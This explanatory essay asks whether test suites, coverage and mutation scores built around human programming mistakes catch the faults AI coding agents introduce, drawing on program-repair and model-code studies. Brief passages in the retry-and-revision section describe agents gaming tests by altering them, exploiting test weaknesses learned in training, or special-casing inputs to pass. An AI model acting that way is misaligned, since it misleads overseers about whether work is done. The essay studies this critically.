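# Do test suites built for human mistakes miss the defects AI coding agents introduce?

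## How tests, coverage and mutation analysis are supposed to catch mistakes

Software testing looks for defects in a program, usually by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Programmers write most of these checks as short programs, keep them with the code, and run them again whenever the code changes. Nobody can try every possible input, so programmers also measure how thorough their tests are. Code coverage is the share of the program's code that runs during the tests. The mutation score is the share of small, planted faults that make at least one test fail.

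Tests and the measures used to judge them were developed around human programmers. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of ISTQB, an international board that certifies testers, begins its account of software failure with a person making a mistake, perhaps because the work is complex or they are tired, rushed or poorly trained. The mistake leaves a fault (or defect) in the code, a place where the program departs from its intended behaviour. When the faulty code runs, it may cause a failure, meaning the program does something wrong or fails to do something it should. Some faults cause a failure every time the code runs, others only in particular circumstances, and some never do.

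Coding agents now write much of the code that these tests check. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository (a project's files and their history), edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little human steering. It does not get tired, so its mistakes may not occur where a tired person's would. Whether tests designed for human mistakes work as well on agent-written code as on human-written code depends first on what those tests can catch.

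### Tests and pull requests

A test consists of an input and a rule, called the test oracle, for deciding whether the program handled that input correctly. The oracle is usually an assertion, a line of code that states the expected result and makes the test fail if the actual result differs.

Take an online shop that charges 5 dollars for shipping and waives the charge when an order comes to at least 50 dollars. A programmer might write this:

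```
def shipping_fee(order):
    fee = 5
    if order.item_total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The programmer then tests it with an order of 10, where the expected fee is 5, and an order of 100, where the expected fee is 0. Both tests pass.

A project's tests together make up its test suite. Much of the suite's work is regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. ISTQB calls regression tests a strong candidate for automation because they run many times and their number tends to grow with every release. Shared projects usually run them automatically on a pull request, a proposed change that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. A server fetches the changed code, builds it, runs the suite and posts the results beside the proposal. A failing test normally holds up the merge. The posted results may also include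 coverage. *Code Coverage Has a Blind Spot*, by elharo, reproduces a report from a recent pull request in which every modified line was covered and the project's overall coverage stayed at 85.95%, or 7,070 of 8,225 lines.

Changes from coding agents go through the same tests as changes from people, and agents often run the suite while they work and revise until it passes. A change that passes every test run on it is called a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. To check correctness, researchers often compare it with the reference patch, which is the fix that the project's developers accepted.

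Testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none, which is the first of ISTQB's seven principles. Another is that the same tests, repeated often enough, become worse at finding new defects. The choice of inputs therefore matters a great deal, and the standard advice on choosing them draws on knowledge of the mistakes people make. Error guessing starts from the kinds of errors that developers tend to make. Boundary value analysis concentrates on the edges of a range because developers are more likely to make mistakes there. For the shop, with prices in whole dollars, that technique calls for testing orders of $49 and $50. The programmer's tests at $10 and $100 are far from the edge.

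### Coverage

Statement coverage and branch coverage are both simple fractions, normally given as percentages:

*statement coverage = executable statements that the tests run ÷ all executable statements*

*branch coverage = decision outcomes that the tests exercise ÷ all decision outcomes*

The shipping function has four executable statements and one decision, with a true and a false outcome. The test with an order of 10 runs three of the statements and takes the false outcome, in which the charge stays, for 75% statement coverage and 50% branch coverage. The test with an order of 100 runs all four statements, but its branch coverage is also 50% because it never takes the false outcome. Together the two tests reach 100% on both measures. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but full statement coverage does not guarantee full branch coverage.

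Coverage is appealing partly because a team can compute it even when every test passes, which is when it is hardest to know whether the program is sound or the suite is weak. It also shows which code no test has run. But running a line does not by itself show that it is correct. A test with no assertions adds as much coverage as a careful one that runs the same code. A faulty line can also run without causing a failure. ISTQB gives the example of a division that fails only when the denominator is zero.

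The shop example has the same problem. If the programmer had typed `>` where the requirement calls for `>=`, the tests at 10 and 100 would still pass and both coverage figures would still be 100%, but a customer whose order came to exactly 50 dollars would pay 5 dollars too much.

### Mutation analysis

Mutation analysis looks for this kind of gap by planting faults in the program. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a student paper in 1971, and the first major publications followed at the end of the 1970s. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The rule that produces the change is a mutation operator, such as "replace `>=` with `>`" or "delete a statement". A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it, and survives otherwise. *Basic Concepts*, the introduction to the Java mutation tool PIT, lists "no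 coverage" as a separate outcome for mutants on lines that no test runs.

Three of PIT's default operators apply to the shipping function. The table lists the fee each version returns. The last row is a mutant that the default operators don't produce.

| Version | Order of 10 | Order of 100 | Order of 50 | Order of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 5 | 0 | **5** | 5 |
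| `>=` becomes `<` | **0** | **5** | **5** | **0** |
| `return fee` becomes `return 0` | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| `50` becomes `49` | 5 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Bold marks a difference from the original. The tests at 10 and 100 kill two of the three default mutants. The one that changes "at least" to "more than" survives, which shows the programmer that the suite needs a test for an order of exactly 50. Adding that test kills the mutant.

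The mutation score puts this in a number:

*mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)*

The score was 67% (2/3) with two tests and is 100% (3/3) with three. The denominator excludes equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave the same as the original code. In an example from PIT's documentation, the code sets a variable to 2 and then checks whether it is at least 1, so changing the check to "more than 1" makes no difference. Excluding equivalent mutants can change the score substantially when there are few mutants. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) gives an example in which the tests kill one of four mutants, for a score of 25%, or 33% after the one equivalent mutant is removed.

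No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, because the problem is undecidable. People therefore inspect the surviving mutants or accept an approximation. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) exclude duplicates and mutants that do not compile, but keep equivalent mutants, reasoning that their share is usually negligible. The resulting score slightly understates how well the suite detects mutants.

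A score of 100% also depends on which operators the tool uses, because it shows only that the tests catch the mutants those operators produce. PIT has an operator that lowers a constant by one, but it is off by default. The resulting mutant, in the last row of the table, waives shipping from 49 dollars up, and the tests at 10, 50 and 100 all miss it. Counting that mutant lowers the score to 3/4 until someone adds a test at 49.

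Within its catalogue of mutations, mutation analysis is usually at least as demanding as coverage. Only a test that runs a statement can kill the mutant that deletes it, so a suite that kills all such mutants has full statement coverage. Similarly, a suite has full branch coverage if it kills every mutant that replaces a condition with a constant "true" or "false". Mutation analysis takes more computing time, because every mutant needs its own test runs, and *Fault-Based Testing* puts the possible number of mutants at the square of the program's size. PIT reduces the work by first recording which tests run which lines, then trying each mutant only on the tests that run the mutated line.

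### The two assumptions about programmers

Real faults are often more complicated than a swapped comparison sign. The argument for judging a test suite by whether it catches such small changes goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) and rests on two assumptions.

One is the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that programmers write nearly correct programs. Two years later, the same three researchers and Timothy Budd stated it precisely in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980). *P* is the program, and *f* is the function it ought to compute. Under the hypothesis, either *P* computes *f*, or some program *Q* "close" to *P* does. The close programs, which form the set Φ, are those that reflect errors a competent programmer could have made.

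Suppose that *P* gives the right answer on every test, and that every program in Φ that is not equivalent to *P* gives a different answer from *P* on at least one test. Then *P* must be correct. If it were not, the correct program *Q* would be in Φ and would differ from *P* on some test. Since *Q* is always right, *P* would be wrong on that test, which contradicts the first assumption. The argument holds as long as Φ contains the correct program.

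Φ is far too big to run, so real tools use only a small subset, the programs one little change away from *P*. This relies on the other assumption, the coupling effect. DeMillo and colleagues say in their abstract that tests which uncover simple errors are "in many cases" also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. *Fault-Based Testing* gives a reason to believe this. A complex change amounts to several small ones, and a test that exposes one of them may expose the whole, unless the effect of one hides the effect of another. According to liuliujie's reading notes on *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo and colleagues had no hope of proving the coupling effect in general. They offered it as an empirical principle, and their evidence included more than 22,000 mutants with multiple changes, all of which the tests killed.

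A proof is possible for sufficiently simple programs. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, which list combinations of yes/no conditions and the actions to take for each. A table with *n* conditions can have 2ⁿ different inputs, but it has at most two mutants per entry, so a fairly small set of tests can kill them all. Budd and colleagues proved that any set that kills them all also distinguishes the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions, provided, among other things, that no two rules prescribe the same set of actions. Without that restriction the result fails, and they give an example of two tables that treat one input differently but agree on a set of tests that kills all the mutants of the first.

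The same idea extends from artificial faults to real ones. A real fault is coupled to mutants when tests that catch those mutants also catch the fault. If the shop's programmer had written `> 55`, the test at 50 that kills the `>` mutant would catch this fault too. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, found coupling for 73% of 357 real faults in human-written Java programs. There is also a graded measure of the resemblance between a mutant and a real fault, the Ochiai coefficient, which Wang and colleagues use:

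*Ochiai = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the fault)*

Suppose the tests use the inputs 10, 50, 55 and 100. Only the test at 50 fails on the `>` mutant, while the tests at 50 and 55 both fail on the `> 55` fault, so the similarity between the mutant and the fault is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A value of 1 would mean that the same tests fail on both.

*Fault-Based Testing* recommends mutation analysis even to a reader who doesn't fully accept either assumption. But the chapter cautions that any conclusion about software quality is only as good as the fault model, the description of what faults look like, and that hard data about real faults should replace guesses. The established measures rely on a model of human faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes that model as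 assuming that faults cluster around conditional boundaries, that the code has little redundancy, and that a human reader can follow its complexity. The paper points out that AI-written code may not fit this description.

### Triggering and detecting

For a test to catch a fault, the fault has to change the program's behaviour on that test, and the oracle has to flag the change. Hamidi and colleagues define the two steps separately. With *p* for the correct program, *f* for the faulty one and *t* for a test:

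*t triggers f when output(f, t) ≠ output(p, t)*

*t detects f when t triggers f and output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t)*

A suite triggers or detects a fault if at least one of its tests does. Its trigger rate is the share of faults in a collection that it triggers, and its detection rate is the share that it detects. The detection rate cannot exceed the trigger rate.

The version of the shipping function with `>` typed by mistake returns 5 for an order of 50, where the correct program returns 0, so a test with that order triggers the fault. If the assertion requires a fee of 0, the test fails and someone looks into it. If the assertion only requires that the fee is not negative, the wrong fee passes. In the worst case, a programmer or tool writes the assertion by running the faulty function and copying its output. The expected fee is then 5, so the test passes until somebody repairs the function, and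 then it fails.

Mutation analysis has a version of this problem, because its textbook definition of "killed" compares the mutant with the original program, which may itself be wrong. *Fault-Based Testing* describes a program for converting line endings that one of its authors used regularly and believed to be correct. A test with mixed line endings was expected to kill a certain mutant but did not, because the mutant and the original failed in the same way. Comparing the output with an expected result would have exposed the fault.

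### A wrong line and a missing requirement

Every fault in the shop example so far has been an incorrect line of code, one that makes the required comparison but gets it slightly wrong. Suppose instead that the shop's requirement applies the 50-dollar threshold after discounts, and the function never reads the discount included in each order. A customer who uses a 15-dollar coupon on 60 dollars of goods spends 45 dollars and should pay for shipping, but the function waives the fee.

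Tests for orders of 10, 50 and 100 without coupons all pass. Statement coverage, branch coverage and the mutation score with the default operators are all 100%. Adding a test at 49 does not help, because the function contains no discount code for a test to execute or a tool to mutate.

A correct program would score lower on the same three tests. Its function would begin by computing the item total minus the discount, and one of PIT's default operators turns a minus into a plus. When every discount in the tests is zero, plus and minus give the same total, so this mutant survives and the score is 3/4, or 75%, compared with 100% for the faulty program. The surviving mutant would lead the correct program's author to add a test with a discount, but the faulty program has no surviving mutant to prompt such a test.

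Testers call this a fault of omission. ISTQB lists it as a weakness of all white-box techniques, in which the tester derives tests from the code. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives a short example like the shop's. A function call can return success, a recoverable error or a fatal error, but the code checks only for the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for success and the fatal error reach 100% coverage. Only a test for the recoverable error exposes the bug, but that test looks redundant because it doesn't increase coverage.

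Marick (2000), in *Faults of Omission*, distinguishes omissions in the coding, in the design and in the requirements, and the stage affects who can find the fault. If the shop's written requirements mention discounts and the programmer overlooked them, a tester who works from the document has a reason to try the 60-dollar order with the coupon. If nobody wrote the rule down, that tester has no more information than the programmer had, and the fault will probably go unnoticed until someone who knows what the shop wanted looks at a bill.

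The founders of mutation analysis included missing control paths and missing actions in their list of the forms that program errors take, as liuliujie records. The discount fault is also small. One subtraction would repair it, so the program's text is very close to that of a correct one, as the competent programmer hypothesis requires. But the usual mutation operators alter or delete existing code, and none of them would add a subtraction of a field that the function never mentions. Catching the fault therefore depends on the coupling effect, which here is a matter of luck, because a test written for some other reason would have to include a coupon that takes an order from above 50 to below it.

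Budd and colleagues' competent programmer also "had a good understanding of the task to be performed". A programmer who left out the discount rule lacked that understanding, at least for that part of the task, and an AI model may lack it too when it receives only a short written request. Hamidi and colleagues trace many errors in model-written code to under-specified prompts and to ambiguous or contradictory descriptions.

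## Four answers to the question

The case for coverage and mutation analysis rests on the assumption that programmers make small mistakes of familiar kinds. People disagree about what happens when the programmer is a coding agent. Some think agents make new kinds of mistakes, while others think test suites were already too weak for human-written code. A third group blames the practice of making repeated attempts until one passes the tests. Finally, some practitioners think the existing tools are good enough if teams use them.

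### Models make different mistakes

Developers tuned their review habits, quality checks and tools on code that people wrote. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) argue in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* that if model-written code differs from it systematically, "those defenses are aimed at the wrong targets". Models sometimes invent libraries, for example, and a reviewer used to colleagues' mistakes may not think to check whether a library exists. Tests may have similar gaps. Improta and colleagues warn that code without error handling or edge cases "fails in ways unit tests do not catch" (a unit test checks one small part of a program, such as a function). The shop's missing discount was this kind of fault.

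Hamidi and colleagues extend the argument to the measures of test quality. Just and colleagues found coupling between mutants and most of the human faults they studied, but Hamidi and colleagues report no such coupling for model-written faults and conclude that models "make a different kind of mistakes than humans". If so, Budd and colleagues' argument would no longer apply, because Φ, their set of programs close to the one written, might not contain the correct program. On this view, the remedy is new measures designed around models' mistakes.

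Different faults make tests less effective only if they are also harder to catch. Improta and colleagues often found unused parameters in model-written code, but an unused parameter may never make the program do anything wrong. Hamidi and colleagues themselves found most model-written faults trivial to catch. They also trace many of the missed faults to wrong assertions, which could let a person's mistake through just as easily.

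### The tests were always weak

Wrong patches passed tests well before language models wrote code. In automated program repair, a tool receives a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, made variants of the program by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the code, ran the tests on each variant, and stopped when one passed them all.

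GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in open-source C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches and found correct patches for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 reported repairs, no patch even gave the right output on the tests. Some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. In the tests for the programming language PHP, the patched version also ran the test script, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

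That left 110 patches that actually passed. Of these, 104 were equivalent to deleting some code or making the program return early. Often one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. In the image library libtiff, a check against integer overflow contained a mistake, and the patches removed the whole check. This reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 defects and plausible ones for 27, compared with 2 and 18 for GenProg.

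In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem with two test suites in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a first-year programming course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment, and the researchers made the other, mostly with an automatic tool, to cover every branch of a correct solution. GenProg and a similar tool repaired the programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers judged the patches on the other suite. The median patch from each tool passed 100% of the instructor's tests but only 75% of the others. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with statistical models that fit their training data but do badly on new data.

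One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg used the automatically generated tests to produce a version that usually returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first. This version passed all six tests, but it returned 8 for the inputs 6, 2 and 8, where the student's original had correctly returned 6.

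The students overfitted too. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' final programs and the tools' patches on the held-out tests. The tools' patches were also better when the suite used to build them was more thorough. This suggests that the quality of the tests matters more than who or what wrote the code. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reach a similar conclusion after auditing 33 studies of repair tools and coding agents. They argue that a patch's correctness can be established only from its behaviour, even when a human wrote it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, apply the program repair term "plausible patch" to agents because test suites are rarely exhaustive.

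But beginners' homework is weak evidence about professional programmers, and Qi and colleagues thought that authorship did matter. They suggest that a weak suite may be adequate for human developers, who understand the application more broadly and want the patch to be correct, but not for a tool guided only by whether the tests pass. A modern agent can read the issue and the surrounding code, so it has much more information than GenProg had, but how much this narrows the gap with human developers is an open question.

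### Trying until the tests pass keeps the faults they miss

Program-repair research also suggests that the search for a passing patch contributes to the problem. According to Wu and colleagues, Long and Rinard found that wrong patches that pass the tests can outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a tool accepted an early passing patch, letting it consider more candidates reduced the number of correct repairs it found.

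The following numbers are invented to show how this works. An agent attempts 1,000 similar tasks once each and gets 400 wrong. Of the wrong attempts, 320 have faults that are easy to catch, and the tests catch 95% of these. The other 80 have faults that are hard to catch, and the tests catch 20% of these. The tests never reject correct code.

| Attempts | Number | Fail the tests | Pass the tests |
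|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Wrong, easy to catch | 320 | 304 | 16 |
| Wrong, hard to catch | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 | 680 |

The suite caught 80% of the wrong attempts, but 80 of the 680 attempts that passed (11.8%) are still wrong. Hard faults made up a fifth of the wrong attempts before testing and four fifths (64 of 80) afterwards. Running the same suite again would not catch any of these 80.

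Suppose the agent discards the 320 failures and retries those tasks until they pass, with the same chances on every attempt as before. In each round, 68% of the attempts pass, and 11.8% of those are wrong. When all 1,000 tasks have passing code, retrying has raised the number of correct solutions from 600 to about 882. The other 118 or so are wrong, and about 94 of those have hard faults. Because every task now shows a passing result, the test report doesn't distinguish the wrong solutions from the correct ones.

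Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about unit tests and language models. Retrying cannot reduce the chance that a passing solution is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing a team pays for. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and *s* the probability that it passes at all. With up to *N* independent attempts at a task,

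*probability of ending with a correct solution = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)*

In the example, *a* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.68. The probability is 60% with one attempt, 79% with two and 85% with three, and it levels off at *a/s*, or 88.2%. Raising that limit requires better tests or a better model.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the result worse. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% of the time on the other half, and the tests still catch 80% of wrong attempts on both. The first round still gives 680 passes, 80 of them wrong. But most of the retries now go to the difficult tasks, where nearly a third of passing solutions are wrong, so about 170 of the final solutions are wrong instead of 118. Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on a set of short programming problems. When they set the harm of a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a correct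 one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

Agents rarely start afresh, though. They usually read the failing test and revise, so the attempts are no longer independent. This can help or hurt. If the shop's function waived the fee only above 55 dollars, the test at 50 would fail. The agent might correct the threshold. Or it might add a special case for orders of exactly 50, which would pass while customers spending 51 to 55 dollars still paid for shipping. Suppose that the agent gets all 320 failures to pass, and that *g* is the share that it truly repairs. The number of wrong solutions at the end is then

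*80 + 320 × (1 − g)*

When *g* is 95%, the total is 96, which is better than starting over. When *g* is 80%, the total is 144, which is worse. The break-even point is a *g* of about 88%.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of revision with two older models on 449 real issues from Python projects. New issues seldom come with tests, so a separate tool used the same model to write one for each issue. The researchers then checked the final code against the projects' own hidden tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first attempts passed the generated test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. When the model revised the 220 attempts that had failed the generated test, another 22 passed it, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. This raised the share of passing attempts that were wrong to 25.5%.

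One issue concerned how the web framework Django displays stored data. The generated test checked a single ordinary value, which the revised code handled correctly. But when a value could not be converted to the standard format, the code showed an empty placeholder, while the hidden test required the value itself. Even when the model was told only that the test had failed and was not shown the test, 8 of the 14 patches that then passed were wrong.

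The 220 failures probably included many of the harder tasks, so the high error rate after revision may not be due to revision alone. Wu and colleagues also caution that the experiment covers only one revision loop and does not show that every kind of test-guided revision makes code worse.

Training can have the same effect. Developers often train the next AI model on solutions that passed a set of tests, so its training examples include any wrong solutions that passed. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests. The extreme case is test gaming, which means passing the tests without accomplishing the task, for example by altering the tests.

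Human programmers also revise their code until the tests pass, so this argument does not depend on agents making unusual mistakes. Agents would differ in degree, because they can make many attempts with little effort and their training may have rewarded them simply for passing tests. A person who knows what the shop wanted has a reason to reject the special case for 50 dollars even though it passes the test.

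### The existing tools are good enough if teams use them

Many practitioners conclude that teams have been wrong to judge their tests by coverage. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated mutation testing "Trial" in its *Technology Radar* in April 2026 and moved it up to "Adopt" in November. AI coding assistants produce large numbers of tests, and superficial ones can raise coverage without checking anything important. Some pass whatever the code does, because they have no assertions or because they test a stand-in instead of the real component. Mutation testing exposes such tests by changing the code and showing that they still pass.

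Security auditors have seen the same weakness in practice. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (April 2026) says that coverage "measures execution, not verification". The company describes a serious vulnerability in Arkis, a blockchain finance system, that would have let attackers drain funds. Coverage figures had not revealed it, but mutation testing led the auditors to it.

The traditional objection to mutation testing is the time it takes. Trail of Bits calculates that running a five-minute test suite on each of 1,000 mutants would take 83 hours. Its new tools, MuTON and mewt, can first run a few fast, relevant tests on each mutant, then run the full suite only on those that survive. Thoughtworks advises teams to limit mutation testing to selected packages or recently changed code. Agents may also reduce the labour, since they can plant the faults and run the tests as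 they work. Trail of Bits uses them to separate the surviving mutants that matter from the harmless ones.

Letting the agent write the missing tests is riskier. Suppose that changing `priority >= 2` to `priority > 2` makes no test fail. An agent can kill this mutant with a test requiring the program to act when the priority is exactly 2. But Trail of Bits points out that acting at 2 may be the bug, in which case the new test would fail when someone fixed it. The company wants agents to stop and ask when the intended behaviour is unclear. Answering them would take some of the human attention that teams hoped to save.

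Neither recommendation includes a comparison of how well mutation testing catches human-written and model-written faults, and Trail of Bits was announcing its own tools. The case for finding tests that check nothing is strong whoever wrote the code. It is less clear that a suite with a high mutation score will catch the faults agents introduce, particularly requirements they fail to implement.

### Where the answers disagree on the facts

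The four positions are partly compatible. Test suites may always have been weak, for example, and repeated attempts may make that weakness more costly. But they lead to different expectations on several points that researchers can check:

- Do models and people make different mistakes when they write code for the same tasks, and are the models' mistakes harder for tests to catch? If the difference is small, there is little reason to design new measures around models.
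- Does a higher coverage figure or mutation score mean that a suite will catch more model-written faults? The practitioners' advice depends on this much more than the case against weak tests does.
- How many wrong changes from agents get past the tests of real projects, and would as many wrong changes from people get past the same tests?
- How often do agents pass by exploiting the tests, and does this become more common with more attempts or with training that rewards passing?
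- Can new tests catch the wrong code that existing suites accept, without rejecting correct code that happens to differ from the developers' own solution?

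## Do models and people make different mistakes?

Model-written faults could differ from human-written ones in kind, in frequency or in how hard they are for tests to catch. The last difference matters most for judging a test suite, but most researchers have studied the first two. Many of them never ran the code and instead used static analysis, in which a tool reads a program and warns about suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable. Code can work perfectly despite several warnings or give wrong answers without any, so the warnings don't show whether it would fail a test.

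### Warnings in 787,562 pairs of functions

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human-written and model-written functions in Python and Java, and found the models' code simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts and more leftover debugging statements. In the 2026 version, Improta and colleagues added C, bringing the total to 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 GitHub projects.

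Three models were asked to write a new implementation of each function from its signature (the line with its name and parameters) and its docstring (a short description of what it does). The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

Each language has its own analysis tool, so the researchers translated the warnings into a common scheme, Orthogonal Defect Classification, which sorts defects by the correction they need. Using a variable before giving it a value is an assignment defect, because the repair is to set the value, while tangled branching is an algorithm defect, because the repair is to restructure the logic. The researchers mapped 834 rules to six defect types. For security, they used the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of weaknesses such as buffer overflows.

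| | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a defect warning | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java functions with a defect warning | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C functions with a defect warning | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Unused parameters in Python | 27,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 | 213,000 |
| Unused parameters in C | 17,000 | 23,000 | 88,000 | 53,000 |
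| High-severity security warnings in C | 13,565 | 5,941 | 11,491 | 6,580 |

The mix of warnings differed by author, especially in Python and Java. In Python, more than half of the human warnings were interface defects, which concern how pieces of code use one another. Most of these came from a single rule against using parts of a class meant to be internal, which programmers often break on purpose. In the models' Python, assignment defects were the most common, especially unused function parameters. In Java, nearly half of the human warnings were algorithm defects such as overly complex branching, while DeepSeek-Coder often left in debugging print statements. The contrast was weaker in C, where people, gpt-oss and Qwen had the same five most common warnings in different proportions.

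Neither the models' code nor the human code consistently had more frequent warnings. OpenAI's models had the smallest share of functions with warnings in Python and C, and Qwen had the smallest in Java. But the models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, and every model had more warnings per line of code than people in Java and C.

Some of the contrast may come from how the study was set up. People had often revised the human functions over years in working projects, while the models wrote each function once, without running it or seeing the code around it. The models also had to use the same parameters as the human function, and the docstring, typically about 25 words long in Python and Java, may not have explained them all.

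An unused parameter can be a sign of a missing requirement. If the online shop's function received the discount as a separate parameter and never used it, a static analysis tool would flag the fault that the tests, coverage and mutation score all missed. Improta and colleagues believe the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. The researchers did not measure the functions' correctness, though, because most had no tests to run.

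### Security and the reversal in C

In Python and Java, the models' code generally had more security warnings than human code. GPT-3.5's Python had 13,419 warnings for command injection, a weakness that can let an attacker run commands on the machine, compared with 2,243 in the human code. DeepSeek-Coder's Java had 30,031 warnings about writing sensitive information to log files, compared with 3,736 in the human code.

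In C, the human code had the most high-severity warnings, mainly because of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The human code had 29,164 of these warnings, and the models' code had between 14,231 and 22,454. But the code from all three models had more warnings than the human code for race conditions, where the result depends on the timing of two operations. Improta and colleagues describe this pattern as a redistribution of risk.

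Length accounts for much of the reversal. The human C functions averaged 26 lines and the models' 11, so the human code had more places for warnings. Per 1,000 lines, there were about 4 buffer-overflow warnings for both people and Qwen, 5.5 for gpt-oss and 8.5 for DeepSeek-Coder. For all high-severity warnings, the rates were about 2 for people and Qwen, 1.5 for gpt-oss and 6 for DeepSeek-Coder. These figures are rough, partly because up to 16% of a model's C functions were empty or invalid. The count per line is the fairer measure if the extra human lines handled cases that the models ignored, but the count per function is fairer if those lines did nothing that the task required.

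### A newer model looks more like people

The models in the main comparison are old. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks, 200 in each language. They chose the tasks from a set on which at least two of the older models had each received three or more warnings and had a type of defect or weakness in common.

Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C. They drew 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human functions, and the mix of types was similar. Claude's code lacked the excess of unused parameters and boilerplate that had set the older models apart.

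Claude still differed from people on security, with at least one security warning on 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for people. The gap was widest in Python, where the rates were 28.0% for Claude and 15.5% for people, and Claude had 26 warnings for command injection while people had 8. In C, Claude was close to people on memory safety but had 18 warnings for race conditions, compared with 9 for people. These rates do not apply to ordinary code, because the researchers picked tasks that older models had trouble with. They also come from one model, which again wrote single functions without running them. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that current models make the same kinds of mistakes as older ones.

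### Fewer warnings but more wrong answers

Another study favoured the models on warnings, but it also shows that such a result can mean little. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's Python solutions to programming problems with human ones, using SonarQube, a static analysis tool that labels some of its warnings "bugs". At every level of difficulty, the odds of a "bug" in GPT-4o's code were less than 1% of the odds in the human code.

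The researchers then ran 15 solutions from each group on the example tests in the problem descriptions. All 15 human solutions passed, but only 53% of GPT-4o's did. Some of the failing programs crashed while reading their input, and one returned the same wrong answer for every input. Others passed only one or a few tests. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on 240 of the problems had the best SonarQube results overall but the lowest pass rate, 47%.

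Fifteen solutions are too few for a precise estimate. But the ranking by warnings was almost the reverse of the ranking by tests, so a count of warnings is not enough to determine whether models or people write more faulty code.

### Faults that made tests fail

In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) used failing tests to find faulty code written by models. They used a benchmark of 230 Python functions from real projects, replacing each function with a model's version and running the tests. They left out functions that depended on other code in the project, because the docstring might not give a model enough information to write them. They then sorted 333 of the remaining 1,997 faulty versions by hand into ten bug patterns.

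The table shows each pattern's share of the labels. More than a third of the faulty versions received more than one label.

| Pattern | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the request | 23% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| Missed an unusual case | 6% | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| Used something that does not exist, such as an invented function | 5% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| "Silly mistake", such as identical code in both branches of a decision | 15% | 4% | 8% | 10% |
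| Stopped before finishing | 14% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Used a wrong attribute of an object | 8% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Added something that nobody requested | 7% | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| Followed an example in the prompt too closely | 8% | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| Broke the language's syntax | 9% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Passed the wrong type of input | 7% | 9% | 3% | 6% |

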